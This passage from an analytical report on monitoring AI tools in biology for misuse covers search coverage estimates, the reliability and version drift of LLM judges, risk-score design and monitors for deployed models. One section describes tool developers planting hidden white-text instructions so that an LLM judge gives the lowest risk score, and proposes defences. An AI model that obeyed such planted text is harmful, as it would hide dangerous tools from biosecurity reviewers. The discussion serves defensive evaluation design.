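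Suppose that one search finds 300 tools, another finds 200, and 120 tools appear in both. Together, they have found 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different tools. Of the 200 tools in the second search, the first search had also found 120, or 60%. If the first search finds 60% of tools in general, then its 300 tools are 60% of the total, and the total is 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. Both searches therefore missed about 500 − 380 = 120 tools. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number found by both.) The general formula is:

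Estimated total = (tools in first search × tools in second search) ÷ tools in both

The formula works only if the searches are independent, meaning that a tool found by one search is no more likely than any other tool to be found by the other. Real searches tend to find the same tools. Two keyword searches will both find a famous model with a clear abstract, and both will miss a model that has no paper. The overlap is therefore larger than it would be if the searches were independent. Since the formula divides by the overlap, its estimate of the number of tools is too low.

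Suppose another 200 tools exist only as code, with no paper. Neither search can find them, so the counts are still 300, 200 and 120, and the estimate is still 500. But the real total is 700, and the searches have missed 320 tools instead of 120.

The same thing happens when tools are merely hard to find. Suppose there are 200 famous tools and 800 obscure ones, and two searches each find 90% of the famous tools and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 260 tools, and about 170 appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 400, although there are 1,000. Someone relying on it would think the searches had found nearly everything, when they had missed about two-thirds.

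Epoch could try the method by counting how many of its final models came from Semantic Scholar, how many from OpenAlex and how many from both. But these indexes contain many of the same papers, and Epoch searched both by keyword, so the estimate would probably be far too low. Epoch would do better to compare the papers with tools found some other way, perhaps by searching code-sharing sites or asking biologists what they use. Figalová's team had a similar problem. They read full texts only for papers that at least one of four screening workflows had kept, so nobody knows how many eligible papers all four rejected.

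Poor matching can instead make the estimate too high by making the overlap look too small. If one search lists a tool under its name and the other lists it under the title of its paper, a program may count it as two tools. Epoch's database would be prone to this, since its prompt has Gemini enter "[Unnamed model]" whenever the authors didn't name their model.

### How often to search again

Epoch describes one run of its pipeline and doesn't commit to a schedule for repeating it. The citation counts in the database date from 2 February 2026, almost three months before publication. If the 34,000 candidates were spread evenly over the roughly 18 months the search covered, a monthly search would find about 1,900 new papers and identify about 65 new models. A language model could screen 1,900 abstracts for a few dollars, so the search itself could easily run monthly, though keeping up with the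 rest of the work may be harder.

Living systematic reviews in medicine, which are meant to be updated as new studies appear, can fall behind. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) followed up 25 such reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. By June 2023, 13 of them had never been updated. Six had announced a fixed schedule, but only one had kept to it. In the 16 treatment and prevention reviews that were still supposed to be live, the reviewers had dealt with 118 relevant trials and had yet to deal with another 119 that were available.

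The delays came from both searching and publishing. Teams typically searched again after 199 days and took 152 days to publish a review after each search. A trial published the day after a search could therefore take about 351 days to appear in a review. The teams blamed lost funding, fading commitment and slow editors, as well as the burden of screening. Language models could reduce the screening burden but would do little about the other causes.

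One team that kept going separated the search from the full update. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's review of e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking. Software searches on the first working day of each month, and two people independently screen the results within a week, so the team should learn of any new study in its databases within about five and a half weeks. The team shares what it finds every month but redoes the full review only when new evidence could change the conclusions or how certain the team is of them. This happened three times in 30 monthly searches. A tool-monitoring team could work similarly, with an automated search every month and expert assessment only when the results warrant it.

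The e-cigarette team also keeps revising its search terms as people invent new words for the devices. Revision is at least as necessary in searches for biological tools, because a keyword list from 2024 might miss a type of model named later. The count of new tools would then seem to level off while the field kept growing.

Automated searches need maintenance. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a living review, used to rely on software that collected new references daily. The programming aged and became unreliable, and the team noticed that the automated PubMed search gave different results from the same search done by hand. They stopped using the software and now screen new papers once a year. A monitoring team could catch the same problem early, with little effort, by occasionally running a search by hand and comparing the results.

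Some newer reviews adjust their search schedules in response to events. One on *plasma-concentrations of antipsychotic drugs* plans a search every six months, or every three months if publications suddenly increase. Another, on *anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, also plans to search every six months but allows an extra update after a major drug approval or an important trial. Both are protocols, so they don't show whether the researchers will manage to follow these plans.

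Readers need to know which parts of the work a team's update interval applies to. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, the reporting standard for living reviews, calls for separate schedules for the search, screening, data collection, analysis and publication. A database of biological tools could similarly date each step. Otherwise, "updated monthly" might mean that experts look at the new tools every month, or only that a program collects a list of papers.

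## How reliably can a language model apply a fixed rubric?

After a search finds a tool, the tool has to be scored. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a document and scores it against a rubric. RAND plans to use a language model for RIO's first risk screening, but nobody seems to have published a test of an LLM judge that rates biological tools for misuse risk. In the closest large test, a language model scored biology papers.

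### Scoring 1,000 biology preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, scored the titles and abstracts of bioRxiv preprints for signs of dual-use research. Their results help to show how an LLM judge behaves, but they don't indicate how many AI tools are dangerous, because the study scored only papers.

The team began with 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. A program kept the 2,361 (4.5%) that contained a term from a fixed list, which the team based on American and international oversight lists. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria.

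| Group of criteria | Number | What they cover | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research of concern | 9 | Types of result that oversight policies treat as sensitive | 114 |
| Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | 3 | Whether the research involves such a pathogen, its enhancement or its spread | 142 |
| Governance | 5 | How much practical detail the abstract gives away | 53 |

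Each score ran from 0, for no evidence, to 5, for explicit evidence. GPT-4.1 scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time in case the order affected its answers. The team flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. A single point in one run could therefore decide the outcome, since changing scores of 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 3 and 3 would bring the average below 3.

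In total, 232 of the 1,000 papers (23%) were flagged, 13 of them in all three groups. The share of Red tools in RAND's index is also 23%, but the two figures measure different things. The 1,000 papers came from the 2,361 that passed the keyword filter. If the same rate held for all 2,361, about 550 would be flagged, or roughly 1% of the original 52,713. This estimate is rough because the most recent papers may differ from the rest and the filter may have missed some relevant ones.

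Sharma and colleagues stress that the scores measure what information is available and do not account for the skills and equipment someone would need to cause harm using an abstract, or the regulations that might stop them. A flagged paper is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and many of the flagged papers may well have come from people working on vaccines or disease surveillance.

The team also scored 1,000 papers that should have had almost nothing to flag. The average score was 0.020 for 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had rejected, and 0.001 for 500 random papers from arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The judge therefore did not rate every paper as risky. This was an easy test, though, because a judge that can distinguish astronomy from virology may still be unable to distinguish a worrying virology paper from a harmless one. The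 team also showed that the scores differed from random scoring, which would average 2.5, but giving every paper a zero would also have passed that test.

### Do repeated runs agree?

To see how consistent the three runs were, the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each criterion. Alpha compares how much the runs disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

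An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the runs disagree more than they would by chance.

Alpha can be low even when two runs nearly always agree, which matters here because most of the scores in the study were zero. Suppose that two runs score 100 abstracts on one criterion, as either zero or non-zero. Both runs give zero to 94 abstracts and a non-zero score to 2, and they disagree about the other 4, so they agree 96% of the time. But only 8 of the 200 scores are non-zero, so two scores picked at random would disagree only about 7.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − (4 ÷ 7.7), or about 0.48. Sharma's team used a version of alpha for ordered scales, which treats the difference between 0 and 5 as more serious than the difference between 2 and 3.

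By a common convention, results with an alpha of at least 0.80 count as reliable, and those with at least 0.67 are good enough for tentative conclusions. With GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, so no criterion met the higher threshold. Seven met the lower one, and an eighth, at 0.668, meets it only if rounded up. The two least consistent criteria were in the governance group, which the team wrote for this study and has not validated.

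The team repeated the scoring with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Two criteria passed an alpha of 0.80 this time, but the lowest reached only 0.25. According to the paper's table, ten criteria reached 0.67 with this model, but only five of the printed values do. The table also names the nine dual-use criteria differently from the definitions and the instructions to the model. The seventh, for example, is "environmental persistence" in the instructions and "novel platform" in the table. Readers can rely on the overall finding of moderate and uneven consistency, but can't be sure which criterion each of the nine dual-use values describes.

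Consistency varies just as much on other tasks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also had models score the same material three times. The most consistent, Qwen 3, had an alpha close to 0.8 on one test but only 0.56 on another, where its three judgements matched in just 61% of cases. A monitoring team would therefore have to measure consistency on its own rubric, because a good result on another might not carry over.

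### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Agreement between runs shows that a judge is reliable, meaning that it gives similar answers each time, but not that its answers are valid, or correct. If GPT-4.1 misclassifies a routine vaccine test as an attempt to defeat the vaccine, it could easily do so in all three runs, and alpha would be high. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores with human experts on a large scale, but they plan to. Until then, nobody knows how many of the 232 flags an expert would agree with, or how many of the other 768 papers an expert would have flagged.

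Studies that measure both reliability and validity often find a gap between them. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, GPT-4o scored how completely 20 abstracts reported surgical trials. Agreement between its three runs was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, almost as high as the 0.94 between two human experts. Its agreement with the experts was only 0.71 on a similar scale, and with so few abstracts, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.44 and 0.86.

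Averaging repeated scores doesn't close this gap. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays. A model's scores were stable after one or two runs, but on most sets of essays the models were still less accurate than a second trained human marker. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a model that is consistently too harsh.

Adding a second model may not help much if both models make the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three LLM judges to assess legal reasoning about human rights cases, and found that the judges shared a pattern that differed from human judgement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures whether judges' errors are correlated, separately from how accurate each judge is.

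In at least one study, any large disagreement between the LLM judges and the human raters probably comes from the judges, because the human ratings were so consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated the responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.97.

The most worrying result for risk scoring comes from medicine. *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments* (Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Kuitunen and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o rated 100 clinical trials with a standard rubric. The rubric rates the risk that a trial's design biased its results as "low", "some concerns" or "high", much like RAND's three groups of tools. ChatGPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings was generally slight to poor, and it may have rated the risk too low. Newer models may do better.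 A model with the same tendency would miss some of the biological tools that the monitoring is meant to find.

### RAND's autograder for biology answers

RAND has had more encouraging results with an easier task. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an autograder, an LLM judge that scored the instructions 11 language models wrote for common laboratory techniques. It matched human experts in preliminary checks, but the team said they needed a more rigorous study to draw firm conclusions.

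In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a second RAND team (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models as judges on 48 biology answers that three doctoral-level biologists had already marked. Each question had its own checklist of 1 to 22 points. The best judge, GPT-4.1, differed from the experts' average mark by 12% of the scale. The worst, Claude 3.5 Haiku, differed by 26% with the same instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, those errors would be about 0.6 and 1.3 points, and either could move a tool across a threshold.

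Dev's team also asked three people without advanced biology training to mark the answers, and they were off by 19%. After accounting for differences between graders, the team found that GPT-4.1's advantage over these people could have been due to chance. Each person took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 marked all 48 answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16.

These results probably make the task of scoring tools look easier than it is. The autograder had a checklist of what a good answer should contain, so it mostly had to find those points in the text. There is no such checklist for a tool's potential misuse, which the judge would usually have to infer. Dev's team recommends checking any autograder against experts in the field before using it.

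The wording of the instructions affects the results, but elaborate instructions are not necessarily better. Dev's team compared five methods, and the simplest, which puts the whole rubric into one request, did best overall. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that judges agreed with people much more when they answered yes or no than when they could also give partial credit. Part of that improvement is automatic, since it is easier to agree when there are two possible answers than when there are three. On RAND's biology questions, splitting the checklist into separate yes-or-no questions reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16% but raised GPT-4.1's from 12% to 14%. Splitting the checklist seems to help weaker judges most.

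Asking for several scores at once can also cause a halo effect, in which a general impression influences all the scores. When Sunkavalli had judges score each quality of an essay in a separate request, the halo effect fell by half. Sharma's team asked GPT-4.1 for all nine dual-use scores together, so one alarming phrase in an abstract might have raised several of them.

### A new judge can look like a new risk

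On the 1,000 preprints, the average score was 1.162 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b. If a monitoring team switched from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-4.1, its dashboard would show average risk rising sixfold even though the papers had not changed.

The size of this gap is uncertain. GPT-4.1's average of 1.162 is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's charts, in which most scores are zero and few papers reach 1 on any criterion. That average may exclude the zeros, in which case the two averages are not comparable. The paper also doesn't name the model that scored the 1,000 control papers, so it is unclear which average to compare the control scores with.

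Sunkavalli's results on essays provide firmer evidence that changing the judge changes the scores. The 12 judges differed in average harshness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though they all correlated about equally well with human marks. Correlation measures whether a judge puts the essays in roughly the right order, so it can be high even if every mark is 200 points too low. A team could still use a harsh judge to decide what experts read first, but not to label every tool above a fixed score "Red".

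Harshness also changed between versions of the same model. Sunkavalli tested five upgrades, and all of them shifted the scores. The largest shift made a group of students appear to get 133 points worse. He could remove almost all of this false decline by adjusting the scores with essays that people had marked. One of his judges became unavailable partway through the study, when its provider restricted access to the old version. A team that relies on a company's model may therefore have to change judges at a time it did not choose.

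In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer model versions are stricter judges, as many people expect. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference mostly disappeared on a broader set.

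The new version of Mistral had a more serious fault. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score. When the researchers used it instead of the old version to select the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who checked only the comments might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the instructions partly fixed it.

Zhang and Yang match each kind of change to a remedy.

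| What changes | What the team sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The general level of the scores | Scores rise or fall, but the order stays the same | Adjust the scores |
| The order | Some items overtake others | Score the old items again with the new judge |
| The ability to tell items apart | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

They estimate that about 200 test scores are enough to tell which kind of change has happened. They chose their rules for doing this after seeing some of the results, so the rules are still preliminary, though they also worked on two later pairs of models.

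### Text written to influence the judge

Biologists who posted preprints in 2024 presumably weren't trying to influence an LLM judge. Tool developers might try to, once a high score could delay a release or deter a funder. A developer could hide an instruction to give the lowest score by writing it in white text on a white page, which a language model would still read. More often, the influence would be milder and perhaps unintentional, such as a long section about the tool's benefits and safety. A start-up looking for investors might instead raise its score by exaggerating what its tool can do.

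Dev and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate LLM judges, and that these judges tend to favour longer answers and text that they wrote themselves. When Zhang and Yang added irrelevant facts to the proposals, the scores from one pair of models moved at least as much as when they added relevant ones. None of these studies planted misleading text in the description of a biological tool, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

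Some precautions take little effort. Software can remove hidden text before the judge reads a document. A team can also have the judge score each tool twice, with and without the developer's statements about safety, and send the tool to an expert if the scores differ much. Neither precaution helps if the developer leaves a worrying capability out of the document.

### A procedure for checking the judge

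The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from several fields. No organisation appears to have used all of it on biological tools.

The team would first build a set of reference cases, which are tools that experts have already scored. The set should include ordinary, borderline and obviously worrying tools, along with a few copies that contain planted text. RAND's 57 tools would be a natural start, but only 13 of them are Red. Even if a judge correctly identified all 13, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 21%, using a 95% confidence limit. With 60 high-concern cases and no misses, the limit would fall to about 5%. There may not be 60 suitable tools, so experts might have to write some fictional descriptions, which would also be safer to share than a list of real tools of concern.

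Two experts would score each case without seeing each other's scores or the judge's. *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of software that turns written laboratory protocols into steps for people and machines, checked its LLM judges this way. Eight people with three to five years of biology experience scored the sampled answers using the judge's rubric, two to each answer. Hiding the judge's score matters because a reviewer who has just read "no issues found" may look less carefully. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* raises this concern about its own results, because its reviewer worked from draft scores by GPT-5.4.

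The agreement between the two experts shows how much agreement the team can reasonably expect from the judge. If the experts differ by a full point on half the tools, the judge's errors will be hard to interpret until the rubric is clearer. But two experts can agree because both are following a bad rubric. To test the rubric itself, the team could ask other experts who haven't seen it to rank a few tools from most to least worrying, then check whether the rubric produces a similar order.

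Once the judge is in use, experts should keep checking samples of both its high and its low scores. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) did this for a model that sorted papers by subject. Its three authors read 150 abstracts that the model had labelled as biology and 150 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They also checked each subfield separately and found that the model's label was right for at least 93% of the papers it put in ecology, epidemiology or oncology, but for only 72% of those in "other biology". A judge of biological tools might similarly do worst on tools that fit none of the usual categories. The team should record missed risks separately from false alarms, because the two errors have very different consequences.

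Whenever the model behind the judge changes, the new version should first score all the old reference cases. Providers sometimes change a model without saying so. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests that the software occasionally include one reference case among the new items. The case and its human score never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores for these cases must come from the judge. To keep the cases unchanged, the team would need to save a copy of each tool's documentation, since developers often edit their web pages.

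The number of reference cases a team needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. In the same study, 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to correct most of the error that an adjustment can fix. An adjustment can't fix cases in which the judge ranks essays differently than people do.

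Finally, the judge needs an option to mark a criterion as unknown. In the bioRxiv study, GPT-4.1 listed only the criteria it scored 1 or higher, and the software filled in the rest as zeros. A zero could therefore mean that the research was harmless or that the abstract didn't give enough information. Scoring AI tools this way would reward poor documentation. A tool described in two vague sentences could get a lower risk score than the same tool described honestly over ten pages.

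The rubric should include "not enough evidence" as an answer, separate from zero. The judge could also have to quote the passage behind each score, as Epoch's pipeline does for most of its database fields. If it found no passage, software could look for fuller documentation and, if there were none, pass the tool to an expert. The team can test whether the judge recognizes missing evidence by deleting the key paragraph from some of the reference documents. If the deleted paragraph covered who can download the tool, the judge should mark access as "not enough evidence" and keep its other scores roughly the same.

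## How should a risk score change when new evidence arrives?

Assessors first score a tool on the evidence available at the time, and some of that evidence soon goes out of date. A dynamic risk score is one that assessors revise under stated rules when the evidence changes. RAND intends to update RIO continuously, but it doesn't appear to have published rules for revising a score. The triggers below are a proposal, and the tools in the worked examples are invented.

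### What should trigger a new score?

| Event | What assessors should look at again |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version | Every score, because tests of the old version may not apply |
| The developer posts the weights | Availability, and any credit for safeguards that users can now remove |
| An independent group repeats the developer's result | Confidence in the capability score |
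| A laboratory tests the tool's predictions | Confidence in the capability score, which falls if the test fails |
| Somebody connects the tool to an agent | The skill a user needs |
| The developer adds a safeguard | What a user can still do with the safeguard in place |
| Somebody defeats a safeguard | Any score that the safeguard had lowered |

A program could detect a new version number or a working download link by itself, but news of laboratory tests and defeated safeguards usually comes in papers, which a person or a language model has to read.

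Each score revision needs a note explaining its cause. If a developer posts a tool's weights in October, the tool becomes easier to get, and the risk rises then. If a laboratory confirms in October a capability that the developer claimed in January, the tool already had that capability, and the earlier score was too low. If the monitoring team rewrites its rubric or replaces the LLM judge, scores may jump even though the tools and their availability haven't changed.

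How to chart a tool's scores over time also depends on why the score changed. After the laboratory's confirmation, the team should keep the original score on file but correct the charted score back to January, because otherwise the chart would show a sudden rise in capability that never happened. After the release of the weights, the team should leave the earlier scores as they are. After a change of rubric, the team must rescore the old tools before comparing them with new ones.

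When someone defeats a tool's safeguard, the tool's risk score should change for two reasons. The weakness was there from the start, so news of it is new evidence about the tool. Publishing the method also lets more people exploit the weakness, which makes the tool riskier from that day.

### Should component scores be added or multiplied?

Suppose the developers of Courier, the invented gene therapy tool, at first vet every user, and assessors give it 3 out of 5 for capability and 2 out of 5 for availability. The developers then post the weights, and availability rises to 5 while capability stays at 3. How much the combined score rises depends on the formula. The table also includes the invented dough predictor and the powerful tool that only its developer can run.

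| Tool | Capability | Availability | Mean | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, vetted users only | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Courier, public weights | 3 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Dough predictor | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Powerful closed tool | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Adding or averaging the scores lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on the other. With either method, the dough predictor outranks the vetted version of Courier only because anyone can download the predictor. Taking the maximum is worse here, since it gives the dough predictor the same score as the public version of Courier. A maximum makes more sense within the capability score, where a tool that is alarming in one respect should not look safer because it is harmless in four others.

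Multiplying fits the idea that harm requires both a capability and access to it, and it puts the dough predictor below Courier. But it also gives the dough predictor the same score as the powerful closed tool, whose score would rise from 5 to 25 if somebody leaked its weights. A policymaker would want to know about that tool before a leak.

The product also can't show that Courier became two and a half times as risky when its score went from 6 to 15, because the ratings are ordinal, which means that they rank tools without measuring how far apart they are. Another tool that scores 4 on both components has a product of 16, so it seems slightly riskier than the public version of Courier, which has a product of 15. But if the five availability ratings stand for about 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 users, multiplying capability by users gives 300,000 for Courier and 40,000 for the other tool,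 which reverses the order even though the ratings are the same.

A risk matrix, a popular version of this kind of scoring, is a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority, such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that many organisations had adopted risk matrices although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

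Risk matrices are especially misleading when the most frequent risks tend to be the mildest, a problem that *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) takes up from an earlier critique. Suppose a matrix rates probability and severity from 0 to 1, and labels a risk "medium" if just one of the two is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, and its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, but its expected harm is 0.14. If the two ratings add up to 0.75 for every risk, then every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, and a manager would do better by choosing at random than by following the matrix. Something similar could happen with biological tools if developers kept the most capable ones closed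 and released the less capable ones.

Critics usually recommend replacing the ratings with real quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions. Jack Jones, who has a stake in the question because he created a quantitative method called FAIR, accepts simple ratings but rejects multiplying them, according to the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*. However, nobody knows the probability that someone will misuse a given biological tool. An invented probability would look more precise than a rating without being based on better information.

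More elaborate formulas don't remove this difficulty. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for AI systems that multiplies likelihood by impact, applies an exponential function and then adjusts for circumstances such as where a company uses the system. The exponential function makes an explicit assumption about how far apart the ratings are, but somebody still has to choose the function, and a different choice could change the ranking.

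A more modest solution is to show both component scores and write down what assessors should do next for each combination. Software security teams have a similar scheme called SSVC. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes SSVC as a set of questions, on matters such as severity and current threats, whose answers lead to a decision. In a table for biological tools, capability 5 with availability 1 might lead to a check on the developer's security, while capability 3 with availability 5 might lead to a closer test of the tool. Such a table is still a kind of risk matrix, so it can put tools in the wrong order, but experts would have chosen each entry deliberately, and others could challenge it.

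### How much should one new result count?

Many capability claims rest on the developer's own tests. Suppose experts think that one such claim has a 20% chance of being real, meaning that the tool would do what its paper reports when other people use it. An outside laboratory then tests the tool and gets a positive result. The experts judge that this result is six times as likely if the claim is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

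New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is real ÷ chance of it if not)

A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives 1.5, which is odds of 60 to 40, so the new probability is 60%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims like this one, 20 are real and 80 are not. If the laboratory gets a positive result for 60% of the real claims and 10% of the others, it gets 12 positives from real claims and 8 from the others, so 60% of the positives come from real claims. It also gets 8 negatives from real claims and 72 from the others, so a negative result lowers the probability that a claim is real from 20% to 10%.

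The updated probability depends heavily on the starting probability. The same positive result would raise one claim from 10% to 40% and another from 40% to 80%. If experts disagree about where to start, the team should report the range.

The team should report each possible score with its probability instead of averaging them. Suppose Courier deserves a 4 for capability if the claim is real and a 2 if it isn't, and the claim has a 60% chance of being real. Averaging gives 3.2, which is wrong in both cases. "Probably 4 (60%), otherwise 2" is more useful because readers can see that one more test could settle the score.

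### One experiment, four reports

If a second laboratory repeated the test independently and also got a positive result, the odds would rise from 1.5 to 9, a probability of 90%. Suppose instead that the first laboratory's result appears in a preprint, a journal article, a press release and a review. A program that treated these as four independent results would multiply the odds by 6 four times and get 324 to 1, or 99.7%. The correct probability is still 60%, because there has been only one experiment.

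Automated monitoring is prone to counting the same experiment more than once because a search can return several documents that report it. The team could avoid this by giving each experiment an identifier and filing every report of the experiment under it. Results can also be partly independent, as when two laboratories test a tool with the same data. Suppose the probability that a claim is true is 60% after a first positive result. If, given that result, a second positive result is only 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to about 69%.

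Unpublished negative results cause a subtler error. Suppose that five laboratories test the claim independently and publish only positive results. If the claim is false, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of them gets a positive result. If it is true, the chance is 99%. A published confirmation is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and should raise the probability from 20% to 38%, not 60%.

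All these ratios come from expert judgement, but experts can check and improve them. About 60% of the claims they rate as 60% likely should later prove true. This check works for claims about what a tool can do, because other researchers eventually find out, but it is much harder for claims about whether anyone will misuse the tool.

### Why software security can update its scores daily

Software security has two widely used scores for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days, and its developers publish new estimates every day. These estimates draw on published attack code, online mentions of the flaw, and attacks detected by sensors, some of which are decoy computers called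 honeypots.

The developers of EPSS can compare a forecast with what happened a month later and retrain the model, because they observe plenty of outcomes. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cites evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. Some of the evidence comes from industry partners, who share private data so that everyone can use the resulting scores (*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that outsiders can download the scores but not the data or the model.

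The two scores measure different things, so defenders often use both. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, and CVSS alone flags too many vulnerabilities. A team that fixed everything with a CVSS score of at least 7 would have to fix more than half of all published vulnerabilities, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, which helps run EPSS and sells services based on it.

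EPSS scores can also change because the model has been updated, even when no attacker has done anything new. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) attributes swings in the scores to both new threat information and model updates. When Empirical Security prepared to replace version 4 with version 5 in June 2026, it tested both on the same data. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. A team that monitors biological tools could put a version number next to every score so that readers can see when the rubric or the judge has changed.

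EPSS's daily updating is harder to copy. A capability score for a biological tool is roughly equivalent to CVSS, but biology has no equivalent of EPSS because there is no record of thousands of biological attacks a month to train it on. A model trained on a handful of cases would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions. A team could instead forecast observable events, such as whether a closed tool's weights will be public within a year. Those forecasts would be easy to check, but they would predict access to tools rather than harm.

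### Can a monitor work with few outcomes?

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect when an AI model in use starts making more mistakes, even if people can check only a few of its answers. "Risk" here means the model's average error, not misuse.

A second AI model supplies probable answers for the items that nobody has checked. Since some of these will be wrong, the method uses the checked items to correct the estimate:

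Estimated error = apparent error on unchecked items + (true error − apparent error on checked items)

The monitor raises an alarm when the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the average error since deployment has risen by more than a set amount. The method limits the chance of a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks the results. In most of the experiments, the team set this limit at a fairly permissive 25% for the whole run.

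In one test, the team monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each time step brought one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. At step 200, the team began adding questions that the model could not answer, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. The earlier method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which uses only checked answers, raised one at about step 530. The second model therefore shortened the delay between passing the limit and the alarm from about 250 steps to 220. With GPT-4.1, a stronger second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

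In a test on images, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the earlier one at about step 800, while a method with no true answers raised none during the test. The new method also worked on a telecommunications task. In the two tests where the data was deliberately made worse over time, having a modest number of true answers mattered more than adding guesses to them.

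Monitoring biological tools for misuse would require knowing who had misused them. In the question-answering test, the alarm came only after about 500 checked answers, and hopefully there will never be that many confirmed cases of misuse. Expert scores could replace confirmed cases, but the monitor would then track whether an LLM judge still agrees with experts, not whether tools are causing harm. Collecting 500 expert scores would also take 250 working days, at half a day per tool.

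The correction could still be useful on a smaller scale. Suppose an LLM judge rates 12% of 900 tools Red. Experts and the judge both score another 100 tools, chosen at random from the same group. The judge rates 10 of those Red and the experts rate 14 Red. The estimated share that experts would rate Red is 12% + (14% − 10%) = 16%. The team wouldn't know which tools the judge had missed, but it would know that the judge's total was probably too low.

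### Can it work with none?

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a framework in which a monitor infers hidden risk from how an AI system behaves, without needing a true answer at every step. The monitor predicts what the system will do next, measures how surprising its actual behaviour is, and estimates whether the system's data, hardware or model is the likely source of risk. It can then restrict that component, and it updates its predictions as it goes.

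Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant usually cites a source or recommends a review, but when asked about taking two medicines together, it confidently replies that no special monitoring is needed. The monitor had predicted a 4% chance of such a reply. It measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 3.2 and above the chosen limit of 2.5. The monitor then estimates the probability of elevated risk at 97.7% for the data, 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. It requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer, and predicts that the probability for the data will then fall to about 2%.

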